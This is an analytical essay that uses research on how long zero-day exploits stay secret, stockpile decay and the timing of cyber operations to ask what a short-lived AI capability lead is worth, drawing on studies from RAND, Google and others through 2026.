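# Zero-day exploits as an analogy for short-lived AI capability leads

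## Zero-days, capability leads and the comparison between them

A zero-day exploit is a way into a computer system through a flaw that the system's maker does not know about. Its holder can keep using it until somebody else finds the flaw and users install a fix. States use such exploits for spying and sabotage, knowing that each one will stop working sooner or later. Leads in artificial intelligence (AI) are also temporary. The leading company or country is typically some months ahead of the next, and the lead ends when rivals catch up. Whether temporary advantages in computer security have produced gains that outlast them may therefore be a guide to what an AI lead of a few months is worth.

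### One flaw from release to repair

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code before thorough review. Only some of these bugs are vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities cannot be exploited, because no path through the program leads from the flaw to anything useful. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's vendor does not know about, or an exploit for one. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the vulnerability.

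Take an imaginary mail server with one such flaw, and a foreign ministry that runs it.

| Date | Event | Who can use the flaw against the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2021 | The vendor ships the server with the flaw in it | Nobody; no one has noticed it |
| 10 June 2023 | A foreign intelligence service finds the flaw in secret; **the exploit window opens** | Nobody yet |
| 2 July 2023 | The service finishes a working exploit | The service |
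| 15 September 2023 | The service breaks into the ministry | The service |
| 20 May 2025 | A security company finds the same flaw and tells the vendor | The service; the flaw is no longer a zero-day |
| 12 August 2025 | The vendor releases a patch and describes the flaw; **the patch gap opens** | Anyone who can build an exploit |
| 17 August 2025 | Criminals start attacking unpatched servers | The service and the criminals |
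| 30 January 2026 | The ministry installs the patch; **both close** | Nobody |

The 22 days between discovery and working exploit are the median in Ablon and Bogart's data. The other dates are invented.

The exploit window is the period in which an exploit works against a given target, from first discovery to installed repair. Here it lasts 965 days. The patch gap, the time between a repair's release and its installation, takes up the last 171 of them. The length of both depends on the target. A customer who installed the repair on the day it was released would have shut the service out in August. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* points out that a vendor that runs the software for its customers can install a repair as soon as it is finished. Smeets's *A Matter of Time* argues more generally that how quickly a cyberweapon loses its effect depends on the attacker and the defender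 as well as on the technology.

Most attacks can happen during the patch gap. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced a flaw in phf, a directory program that came with two common web servers. A researcher published the flaw in February 1996, and within weeks advisories explained how to fix it. Someone released an automated attack in June, but reported intrusions did not rise significantly until August, and they continued until November 1998. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) similarly found, in data from 11 million computers, that attacks on a vulnerability grew by up to five orders of magnitude once it became public.

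However, those later attacks give a state no advantage over anyone. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* distinguishes private exploitation by the finder from public exploitation by everybody else. In the imaginary case, only the service knew about the flaw for 710 days. After that, its exploit still worked, but others knew about the flaw too.

A collision occurs when two parties independently find the same flaw, as happened with the security company in May 2025. The collision rate is the share of secretly held vulnerabilities that others find and disclose in a given period. It matters most to the owner of a stockpile, a set of exploits kept secret for later use. Ablon and Bogart put the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years after discovery. If such secrets leaked within weeks, stockpiling would make little sense.

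Real timelines are seldom as complete as the one in the table. Analysts often quote the time-to-exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to the first observed exploitation, which is negative when exploitation came first. For the imaginary flaw, it is 5 days if nobody notices the break-in at the ministry and minus 697 days if investigators find it later. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found evidence of a patch for only 15.7% of them, and no record of when anyone had told the vendor. Most of their exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability.

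### What a capability lead is and how it ends

A capability lead is how far one AI developer or state is ahead of another, usually given as the number of months the follower needs to catch up. The term can mean several things, which the economist Li Gan distinguishes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The capability gap is the distance between two systems on some scale of ability. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped improving.

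Catch-up time is longer than the lag in Gan's model, because the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research at some speed *a*, and it learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG* / *a*.

The ratio *u* compares the follower's borrowed progress with its own at the moment the leader halts. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to borrow and must close the rest mostly through its own work. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months, *u* is about 3.9, so the follower is then borrowing roughly 80% of its progress. Both inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. I would put more weight on the structural point that a follower that depends on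 borrowing can stay close to a leader that is still advancing, yet be slow to pass one that has stopped.

Gan uses "diffusion" only for this borrowing. More broadly, it means the spread of a capability to others through independent work, copying, theft or open release. Open release produces an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also describe hostile ways to end a lead. A state can steal a model's parameters, which they think AI companies cannot currently prevent. A competitor can use distillation, which means training its own system on the outputs of the leader's. A rival afraid of falling behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, which would end the lead by stopping the leader rather than speeding up the follower.

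Being ahead in general is different from being the only one able to do a particular thing. Suppose a leader stays six months ahead of its follower for five years. The general lead lasts the whole time, but each new ability is exclusive for only six months, until the follower has it too. A leader can also be ahead on every test and have no exclusive ability that a rival would care about. Whether a general lead is growing or shrinking is open to dispute. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), the evidence on whether cheaper open models are catching up with expensive proprietary ones depends on how one values different levels of capability.

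A zero-day is an exclusive ability, since it gives its holder one way into a system that others cannot yet use. Its closest counterpart in AI is a specific task that only the leader's system can do. A general lead is more like the capacity to develop exploits.

### The argument in premises

The inference from zero-days to AI leads needs five premises.

1. The holder of a zero-day has, for a time, an ability that others lack and cannot readily block.
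2. That ability expires, on a date the holder cannot know in advance.
3. The history of zero-days shows what holders gained before expiry and how much of it remained.
4. A leader in AI also has, for a time, abilities that others lack, and that exclusivity also ends on a date the leader cannot know in advance.
5. What a temporary advantage yields depends mainly on features that zero-days and AI leads share, namely its length, the uncertainty about its end and the use its holder makes of it.
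6. Therefore the history of zero-days is evidence about what a short AI lead can yield.

The first two premises are close to true by definition. Premise 3's appeal to history is weaker than it looks, because a well-run secret operation leaves no public record. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and 11 of them had not previously been known as zero-days. The cases available to study probably overrepresent operations that went wrong or caused visible damage.

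Premise 4 leaves out a difference in how the two advantages end. Once a patch is installed, the exploit stops working for everyone, including its first holder. When a rival catches up in AI, the leader's system still works as before, and the leader loses only its exclusivity.

Most of the disagreement will probably be about premise 5. Analogies with exploits have a poor reputation among experts. When newspapers compared stolen American exploits to stolen missiles in 2017, the security scholar Thomas Rid told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that such comparisons were "intellectually lazy and misleading". The article's reasons were that a vendor can repair the flaw behind an exploit, that anyone can send the code in a text file, and that outsiders can find the same flaw in software on general sale. Like exploits and unlike missiles, AI models are easy to copy and can be rediscovered independently.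 They differ from exploits in that no vendor can issue a patch that removes an AI system's general ability, although defenders can fix the particular weaknesses it attacks.

### Two readings of a short advantage

One reassuring view is that short-lived advantages expire before they change much. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) argues this about cyberattacks. Shutting down a power grid or an airport may be very costly for the target, but engineers soon get it running again, and the balance of power between the two countries is the same as before. Cyber capabilities are also hard to use as threats, because a state that proves it can disable an enemy's radios shows the enemy what to fix. By contrast, a state loses little by revealing its stealth aircraft. Gartzke therefore calls offensive cyber advantages "use and lose" capabilities.

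Some writers on AI policy defend the same reading. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises what it calls the durable lead assumption. The best American and Chinese systems converged even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Those figures are now dated, but they are still a fair reason not to infer a lead from spending. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to let its holder take complete control. They suggest that a country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, even if no single step up the scale would be enough.

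The alarming reading starts from the fact that nobody can undo some of what the holder does during the window. An exploit only gets an attacker in. To keep access, the attacker installs a separate program, which Ablon and Bogart call an implant, and patching the original flaw does not by itself remove it. Stolen information can keep its value even longer. In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett and Smeets (2020) observe that a country's records of names, birthplaces and children hardly change over the years, so a thief can choose when to use them. They also argue that critics such as Gartzke look at operations one at a time. Thefts of missile-defence designs from companies in several countries may each look minor but together let a state skip years of development.

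Gan's model provides a useful check on this worry for AI. In one run, both countries agree to a 36-month pause, and the follower secretly continues. It overtakes the leader, yet the leader restarts after the pause and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower's temporary lead doesn't change who wins the race, so it would matter only if the follower could use it before losing it. Gan has to assume that the follower can do so for the agreement to be worth policing.

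Gartzke, like Harknett and Smeets, accepts that a temporary advantage can have lasting effects when its holder follows it up. He thinks this usually takes military force, while they think there are more ways to do it. Neither position treats how long the advantage lasts as the deciding factor. An hour may be enough to copy a database, and six years of secret access may produce nothing anyone acts on. The time a lead lasts can also benefit the other side, and the UK AI Security Institute has described the lag of open-weight models as time to prepare.

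### The test for a lasting gain

A lasting strategic gain is a relative change in the distribution of power in an actor's favour that persists after the advantage that produced it has ended. The change in power comes from Harknett and Smeets' account of strategic advantage, and the requirement that it last comes from Gartzke.

This test is stricter than irreversibility. Nobody can recover the income a country loses in a week-long blackout, but if both sides then return to their earlier positions, the attacker has gained nothing that counts. In the imaginary case, suppose the intelligence service read the ministry's mail and used it to win better terms in a treaty signed in 2024. That passes the test because the treaty is still in force after the ministry installs the patch. Knocking the mail server offline for a few days would fail. An implant that survives the patch is harder to classify,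 since it extends the advantage but becomes a gain only if the service uses the extra time. Power is also difficult to measure, as Harknett and Smeets concede, and some verdicts will be judgement calls.

Four questions make very different cases comparable:

1. How long did the advantage last?
2. What ended it?
3. What did its holder do with it?
4. What remained afterwards?

Gartzke's main historical comparison is Japan's attack on American and European forces in December 1941. Japanese planners knew their advantage was temporary. Surprise wore off, the American aircraft carriers survived because they were out of port, and the raid mobilised American opinion. Japan used the time as the holder of a short-lived advantage is supposed to, going after the oil fields of Southeast Asia and preparing defences in depth, in the hope that the United States would then accept a settlement. It still had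 to fight a much stronger enemy, and it lost the war.

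## How long a zero-day stays secret

Estimates of how long a zero-day stays secret run from about ten months to almost seven years. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Ablon and Bogart, whose estimate is the longest, followed flaws from the day a specialist found them. Other researchers measured from the first attack they could detect, or looked only at flaws already reported to the vendor. Ablon and Bogart's estimate is the most relevant for a state with a stockpile.

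### 207 exploits from one private group

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, dated 2002 to 2016, from a group of vulnerability researchers to whom they gave the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for what a technically advanced state might hold. It leaves out another 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent, that were too sensitive to share.

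By March 2016, other people had made 75 of the underlying flaws public, and BUSBY had disclosed eight itself. Another 66 were still secret in software that vendors maintained, and 13 were in products that vendors no longer supported. Programmers had removed 21 by rewriting the code, apparently without realising it contained a security flaw. The status of the last 24 was uncertain.

Averaging the ages at which the 75 flaws became public would underestimate how long flaws stay secret, because the flaws that last longest are the ones still secret when the study ends. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and Ablon and Bogart used their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For example, if one of ten flaws becomes public at the age of one year, 90% remain secret. Two others are only 18 months old when the study ends, so they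 drop out of the calculation without counting as disclosed. Then one of the remaining seven becomes public at the age of two. The estimated share that stays secret beyond two years is 0.9 × 6/7, or about 77%.

Ablon and Bogart applied this method to the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and a flaw that was either still secret or public through someone else's work. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The mean is less certain than these figures, because many of the flaws were still secret in 2016 and Ablon and Bogart had to make an assumption about when they would become public. They assumed a constant risk of discovery at every age, which gives a mean life of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. Under that assumption, the first quarter of the flaws would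 take about two years to become public, somewhat longer than the actual 1.51 years.

Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, operating systems, kinds of exploit, and open-source and closed-source software, and none of these predicted with statistical significance whether an exploit would have a long or short life. With only 127 exploits, they could have missed a real difference. Still, this is fairly good evidence for the premise that the holder of a new exploit cannot know in advance whether it will be gone in 18 months or still work in ten years.

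Building the exploit takes very little of that time. The median exploit took 22 days to build, less than 1% of the mean life, and BUSBY finished 71% of its exploits within a month. One in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. These figures exclude the search for the flaw, which researchers told Ablon and Bogart usually takes longer than writing the exploit.

An exploit can also stop working while the flaw it uses is still secret. The survival estimate excludes the 21 flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. Yet several researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working this way, and that independent discovery is less common. The 6.9-year figure therefore probably overstates how long an exploit works against a target that installs every new version.

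To estimate the collision rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined a holder who discards dead exploits at regular intervals, and calculated the share of the stock that others had found and disclosed since the last clear-out. The median was about 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%. Because the rate depends so much on the period, a collision rate quoted without one is close to meaningless.

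A government would most like to know how many of the flaws in its stockpile a rival government has also found. Ablon and Bogart had no rival's stockpile, so they used public disclosures instead, and they call the assumption behind this weak. The flaws found by two agencies that search the same products with similar methods might overlap more than BUSBY's did with public disclosures. They might also overlap less, because an agency with a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more.

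### Shorter lives and higher collision rates

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) found that zero-day attacks began a mean of 312 days before the flaw was publicly disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras used the security company Symantec's records of program files downloaded to computers since February 2008. For each publicly known flaw, they searched the records for the earliest appearance of a malicious file that antivirus software linked to it. For the 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, the gap between first appearance and disclosure ranged from 19 days to 30 months, with a median of eight months.

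This measure starts at the first visible attack, whereas Ablon and Bogart's starts at discovery. An exploit that its owner held unused for five years and then used for ten months would count as ten months. Bilge and Dumitras also describe their durations as lower bounds. Two of the 18 flaws first appear in February 2008, the month the records begin, so the attacks may well have started earlier. The sample also includes only flaws that became public, which leaves out the ones that stayed secret longest.

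Using an exploit widely did not always expose it quickly. The flaw that lasted 30 months, in how Windows handles shortcut files, was also the one used most by attackers, who targeted about 1.5 million computers before disclosure. Similarly, none of the exploit developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart believed that a customer's operation had given away one of their flaws, although they seldom knew what customers did with an exploit.

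Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) made the main challenge to the 5.7% figure in *Taking Stock*. They counted how often different parties reported the same flaw in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of 2,679 flaws, most of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The difference from Ablon and Bogart's results is larger over short periods. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, 11 and 23 times Ablon and Bogart's 90-day figure.

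These are corrected numbers. When the first version came out in July 2017, the security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) examined the data and objected that many of the duplicates came from fuzzers, programs that feed junk input to software until it crashes. Often the same fuzzer had hit the same bug repeatedly. Herr and Schneier (2017) accepted in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had relied on Google's own duplicate labels, many of which Google's testing system had generated automatically. The revised count requires two separate parties to have found the bug, but one of them can still be Google's fuzzer. That seems fair, since an attacker can run a fuzzer too.

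CyberSecPolitics also argued from experience that a professional penetration tester would find a rate of 5% a year believable but would suspect the data on hearing 20%. I wouldn't treat this as a measurement, but penetration testers do work with the kind of flaw that a stockpile contains.

The two studies sampled different flaws at different moments. Every flaw in Herr and colleagues' data had been found and reported, so it was within reach of public bug hunters. BUSBY's specialists may have looked for other flaws with other methods, since a person reading code tends to find different bugs from a fuzzer. Herr and colleagues could also observe duplicates only between the first report and the patch, and more than 60% of those in Chrome and Android arrived within a month. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that bug hunters swarm to any part of a program where one of them has found something.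 A newly reported flaw is therefore likely to be in code that many people are searching, while a stockpiled flaw may be in code that nobody is looking at.

Other biases push the duplicate rate down. Criminals and spies don't report what they find, and once a patch is out, hardly anyone else has a reason to. Herr and colleagues also reasonably object that the rival study's data are secret and amount to about nine usable exploits a year, so nobody can check the result. Even so, BUSBY's exploits resemble an intelligence agency's holdings much more than a list of browser bugs does. Before AI tools became common, a well-chosen secret flaw probably lasted years.

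### Why time-to-exploit is a different measure

Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, only appear to contradict this. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the mean time-to-exploit as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. These figures do not show that exploits which used to last for years now last about a week.

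Time-to-exploit doesn't depend on when someone secretly found the flaw. Suppose an agency finds a flaw in 2018 and first uses it in an attack one week before the vendor's patch in 2025. The flaw stayed secret for about seven years, but its time-to-exploit is −7 days. If the agency had attacked earlier, the number would be more negative, like the −697 days of the imaginary mail server, so a negative mean doesn't show that flaws are staying secret for less time.

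A mean can also hide large differences between cases. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) interprets a mean of −7 days as showing that exploitation routinely occurs before a patch is released. That may be true, but the mean alone does not establish it. If attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though nine of the ten flaws were exploited only after the patch.

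The fall from 63 days could mean that attackers build exploits faster once a patch is public, that zero-days make up a larger share of the flaws they use, or that investigators have become better at spotting early attacks. Whatever the mix of causes, defenders can no longer count on having two months to install a patch. Most of the fall came before AI could have contributed much, and Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

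### Duplicate reports in 2026

The evidence that AI has raised the collision rate comes from people who receive reports of flaws. Someone who reports a flaw privately usually agrees to an embargo, during which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while the developers prepare a fix. In 2026 Red Hat, which sells Linux-based software, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, received duplicate reports of flaws still under embargo. One kernel flaw was reported again after nine hours. About a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

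Ablon and Bogart observed in 2017 that if many researchers used the same technique, they could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Until recently, finding such flaws required scarce specialists who had their own methods. Now many people can run the same few AI models over the same public code, and they are likely to find the same flaws, often soon after a new model comes out.

It is harder to tell how large the rise has been. Samba's figure of a third is 2.6 times the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but they counted mainly severe flaws. In figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders for bugs, the duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two tiers. If Samba's bugs were mostly moderately severe, a third would be only slightly above what was normal in 2017. Near-simultaneous discovery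 is also not new. In 2014, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years. AI is still the most likely explanation for why several projects had the same experience in the same year. A proper estimate would compare one project's duplicate rate, at one level of severity, before and after its bug hunters started using AI.

These reports are much weaker evidence about an intelligence agency's stockpile. The duplicates come from people who report what they find, and mostly involve open-source projects, whose code anyone can give to an AI model. By contrast, about 60% of BUSBY's exploits were for closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's. Ablon and Bogart found that flaws in open and closed software lasted about equally long, but humans were doing most of the searching then, and AI may have since widened the difference.

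The nine-hour interval is the time between two reports, and the flaw may have been in the kernel for years before either of them. If an agency had been using it all along, the secret would have lasted for years and then ended within a day. An agency's exploit may also survive the loss of one flaw, because many exploits chain several flaws together and the developer can sometimes replace the lost one.

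The first version of the duplicate study applied its rates to an outside estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) held. Herr and Schneier withdrew the resulting claim within the month because no public source describes which flaws an intelligence agency keeps. The little direct evidence comes from a leak of NSA exploits. Herr and colleagues note that others had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak. They advise scepticism about this 20% rate, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the five represent.

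### How fast a stockpile decays

If others find and disclose a share *r* of the remaining secret flaws in each period, the share still secret after *n* periods is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 5.7% a year, about 84 of every 100 flaws are still secret after three years (0.943³ ≈ 0.84).

If others instead found a third of the surviving flaws every 90 days, about 19 of the 100 would survive a year, which contains slightly more than four such periods. This second rate is only an illustration. The one-third figure is the share of reported Samba bugs that had a duplicate, and the 90-day period is an assumption.

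| Assumption | Still secret after 1 year | Still secret after 3 years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others find 5.7% each year | 94 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 11.8 years |
| Constant risk, mean life of 6.9 years | 87 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 4.8 years |
| Others find a third every 90 days (illustration only) | 19 of 100 | Fewer than 1 of 100 | 5 months |

The first two rows both come from Ablon and Bogart, but they differ by 19 flaws after three years. One reason is that 5.7% is the rate in a median year. The yearly rates varied a great deal, and a median gives little weight to the occasional year in which many flaws are lost. The other reason is that the two calculations use different sets of exploits. The 5.7% figure includes flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, while the mean life of 6.9 years excludes them. At 5.7% a year, 74 of 100 flaws would still be secret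 after 5.07 years, but in the survival analysis half had become public by that age. A planner estimating how much of a stockpile will be left in three years should probably expect nearer 65 than 84 of every 100 flaws.

On either calculation, a typical exploit lasts many times longer than a six-month AI lead. States that built up stockpiles before 2016 could expect most of their exploits to work for years, so they could wait for a good moment to use them. An exploit with a half-life of five months would be about as short-lived as an AI lead, and its owner would have to use it soon or keep finding replacements.

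Such a steep decline would probably slow, because AI tools would find the easy flaws in the first few rounds, leaving the ones they tend to miss. An agency could also run publicly available models on the software it targets to see which of its secret flaws they find. It would then have a better idea than BUSBY ever had of which exploits were about to expire.

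## When to use an advantage that will expire

Using an exploit now may expose it, but saving it risks losing it to a patch before it is used. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a small mathematical model of this choice, which gives a rough idea of how much sooner a holder should act when an advantage expires faster.

### A threshold for the stakes

The model divides time into periods, here years. The stakes between the holder and the target vary from year to year, and are much higher in a war than in a quiet year. The holder knows this year's stakes, but only how likely each level is in later years. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if its holder uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does not use it now. The discount factor, *w*, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today,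 typically about 0.9.

*S* is usually above zero, because an attacker can often use an exploit again before the target blocks it. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the target must first detect the attack, find the flaw, work out how to recognise the weapon, and write and install a patch.

Suppose the holder uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach some threshold *T*. Let *q* be the chance of that in any year, and *G* the average gain when it happens. The exploit's value *V* is then

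*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*.

In a year of use, the holder gains *G* and keeps the exploit with probability *S*. In any other year, the holder gains nothing and keeps it with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

The same reasoning explains why a threshold is the best policy. If this year's stakes are *s*, using the exploit is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*, so using it is better when

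*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the future value the holder loses by using the exploit. This loss is the same every year, so the holder should use the exploit whenever the stakes exceed it.

For example, let a fair die set the stakes each year, with *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.1. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Use the exploit when the die shows at least | Average gain per use | Value if *P* = 0.95 | Value if *P* = 0.5 |
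|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.26 | **3.92** |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 5.0 | **4.74** | 3.42 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.67 | 1.64 |

At *P* = 0.95, using the exploit gives up 0.9 × 0.85 × 4.74 ≈ 3.6 in future value, so the holder should act when the stakes are 4 but not when they are 3. At *P* = 0.5 the loss is only 1.4, and stakes of 2 are enough. The holder should therefore act sooner and for lower stakes when the exploit expires faster. The first row is the same in both columns because *P* applies only to an unused exploit, and a holder following that row always uses it.

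Stealth has the opposite effect on timing. If *S* rises from 0.1 to 0.8 while *P* stays at 0.95, the exploit is worth almost three times as much. But the best threshold for using it falls from 4 to 2, because the holder can probably use it again.

The best time to use an exploit also depends on how the stakes are distributed. Criminals who sell stolen card numbers face similar stakes every year, so they should use an exploit as soon and for as long as they can. In international politics, a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With *S* = 0.1, the holder should then wait for a payoff of at least 16 when *P* = 0.95. Even when *P* = 0.5, which gives an unused exploit an even chance of expiring each year, the holder should wait for at least 8, the better half of opportunities.

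Axelrod and Iliev thought *P* was close to 1 for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, because other people had rediscovered only 3–5% of them in three years. Ablon and Bogart's later figures give a *P* of about 0.87 to 0.94 a year. At those values, the best threshold on the ordinary die is still 4. At the illustrative rate of a third lost every 90 days, *P* would be about 0.19, and the holder should use the exploit immediately, whatever the stakes.

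### Fitting the model to real decisions

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases, including Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The other three are weaker tests of it than they appear. When Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the malware reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and had cleaned up within four days. Errors in the code suggest Iran acted in haste. Axelrod and Iliev attribute this to high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show it was not passive after Stuxnet. But they have no separate measure of the stakes, and they could have explained a different date the same way. For China's routine industrial espionage, they suggest that either *P* was low or *S* was high.

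Axelrod and Iliev's fourth case is a trade embargo, the only case in which they think the holder chose badly. In 2010 China controlled 97% of world exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China stopped exporting rare earths during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used an advantage with high persistence and low stealth in a minor quarrel.

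They probably underestimated the stealth of China's rare-earth restrictions. When China restricted exports again in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, manufacturers abroad still depended on them. Importers had a strong reason to end that dependence after 2010, but building mines and refineries takes much longer than installing a patch.

### Why some cyberweapons last longer

The model takes *S* and *P* as given. Smeets offers six propositions about why some cyberweapons lose their effect sooner than others. They cover the type of vulnerability the weapon exploits, its means of access, its payload (the part that does the damage), and characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

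*S* is the chance that a resource will still work later if it is used now, and *P* is the chance that it will still work if it is held back. The flaw, the means of access, the payload, the attacker and the defender can each change *S* or *P*. A flaw in code that nobody examines has a high *P*. Access through an insider survives a software patch. A payload that copies files may go unnoticed for years, but one that wipes 30,000 workstations can't. A skilled attacker can disguise the cause of the damage. A defender who installs every patch lowers *P* for flaws that others have found.

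The difference between copying and wiping may also explain why, as Smeets notes, states use cyberweapons much less than espionage tools. Successful espionage leaves the target unaware, so *S* is high and even modest stakes justify it. Sabotage usually reveals itself, and it can reduce the stealth of later operations, even those that use different exploits. Smeets says in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that Iranian engineers would immediately suspect a cyberattack if their centrifuges failed today. Axelrod and Iliev's equation leaves out this effect on later operations.

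Smeets concludes that the transitory nature of cyberweapons benefits great powers. This is probably because they can afford replacements. Suppose a state that loses its exploit has an even chance each year of finding an equally good one. With *P* = 0.95 and *S* = 0.1, its best threshold on the ordinary die falls from 4 to 2, and its position is worth about four times as much as that of a state with one exploit and no prospect of another. A great power can act on smaller stakes and still have an exploit ready for a crisis. Cheap AI tools that find flaws could narrow this gap. They would narrow it less for physical sabotage, which Smeets says also requires engineers and a copy of the target's equipment to test on.

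### Whether holders used up their stockpiles in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which 40 partner organisations would use its new model, Claude Mythos, to find and fix software flaws. Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. A forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, suggested that holders of zero-days might use them as fast as possible, before Mythos found the same flaws.

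This is what the model would predict if *P* fell far enough. Axelrod and Iliev argued that more effort spent looking for flaws would lower both persistence and the threshold, and lead to earlier use. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank expects AI to expose exploits that states have kept for years, and intelligence services to rush to replace them.

The post also gives reasons for doubt. Mythos may not find the kind of flaw that agencies value most, in which case *P* hardly changes. The best opportunities may be so much more valuable than ordinary ones that waiting is still the better choice, as with the die that goes up to 32. Agencies that expect to have their own AI tools may feel less urgency because they can replace the exploits they lose. But I think easy replacement is also a reason to use exploits sooner, since an agency gives up less by using one it can replace.

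Google's counts show some increase in zero-day attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, the group recorded an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. At 11 a month, the total for 2026 would be about 132. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025, and the record was 100 in 2023.

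Google's researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025, an increase of about seven a month. Zero-days account for roughly three of those seven, a substantial minority but much less than one would expect if several agencies were emptying their stockpiles.

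The security company VulnCheck found no such rise. Its report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. For 23.4% of them, the first evidence of exploitation dated from on or before the day the flaw's catalogue entry appeared. The share was 28.9% in 2025 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), 23.6% in 2024. However, a third of VulnCheck's list is flaws in website software such as WordPress plugins, which probably make up little of any agency's stockpile.

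Holders of zero-day exploits may not have been under much pressure to use them yet. Garrity could find published catalogue entries for only 126 of the 23,019 findings Anthropic had reported. But these entries understate how many flaws have been fixed. Schneier (2026) notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws it had found in Firefox with Mythos.

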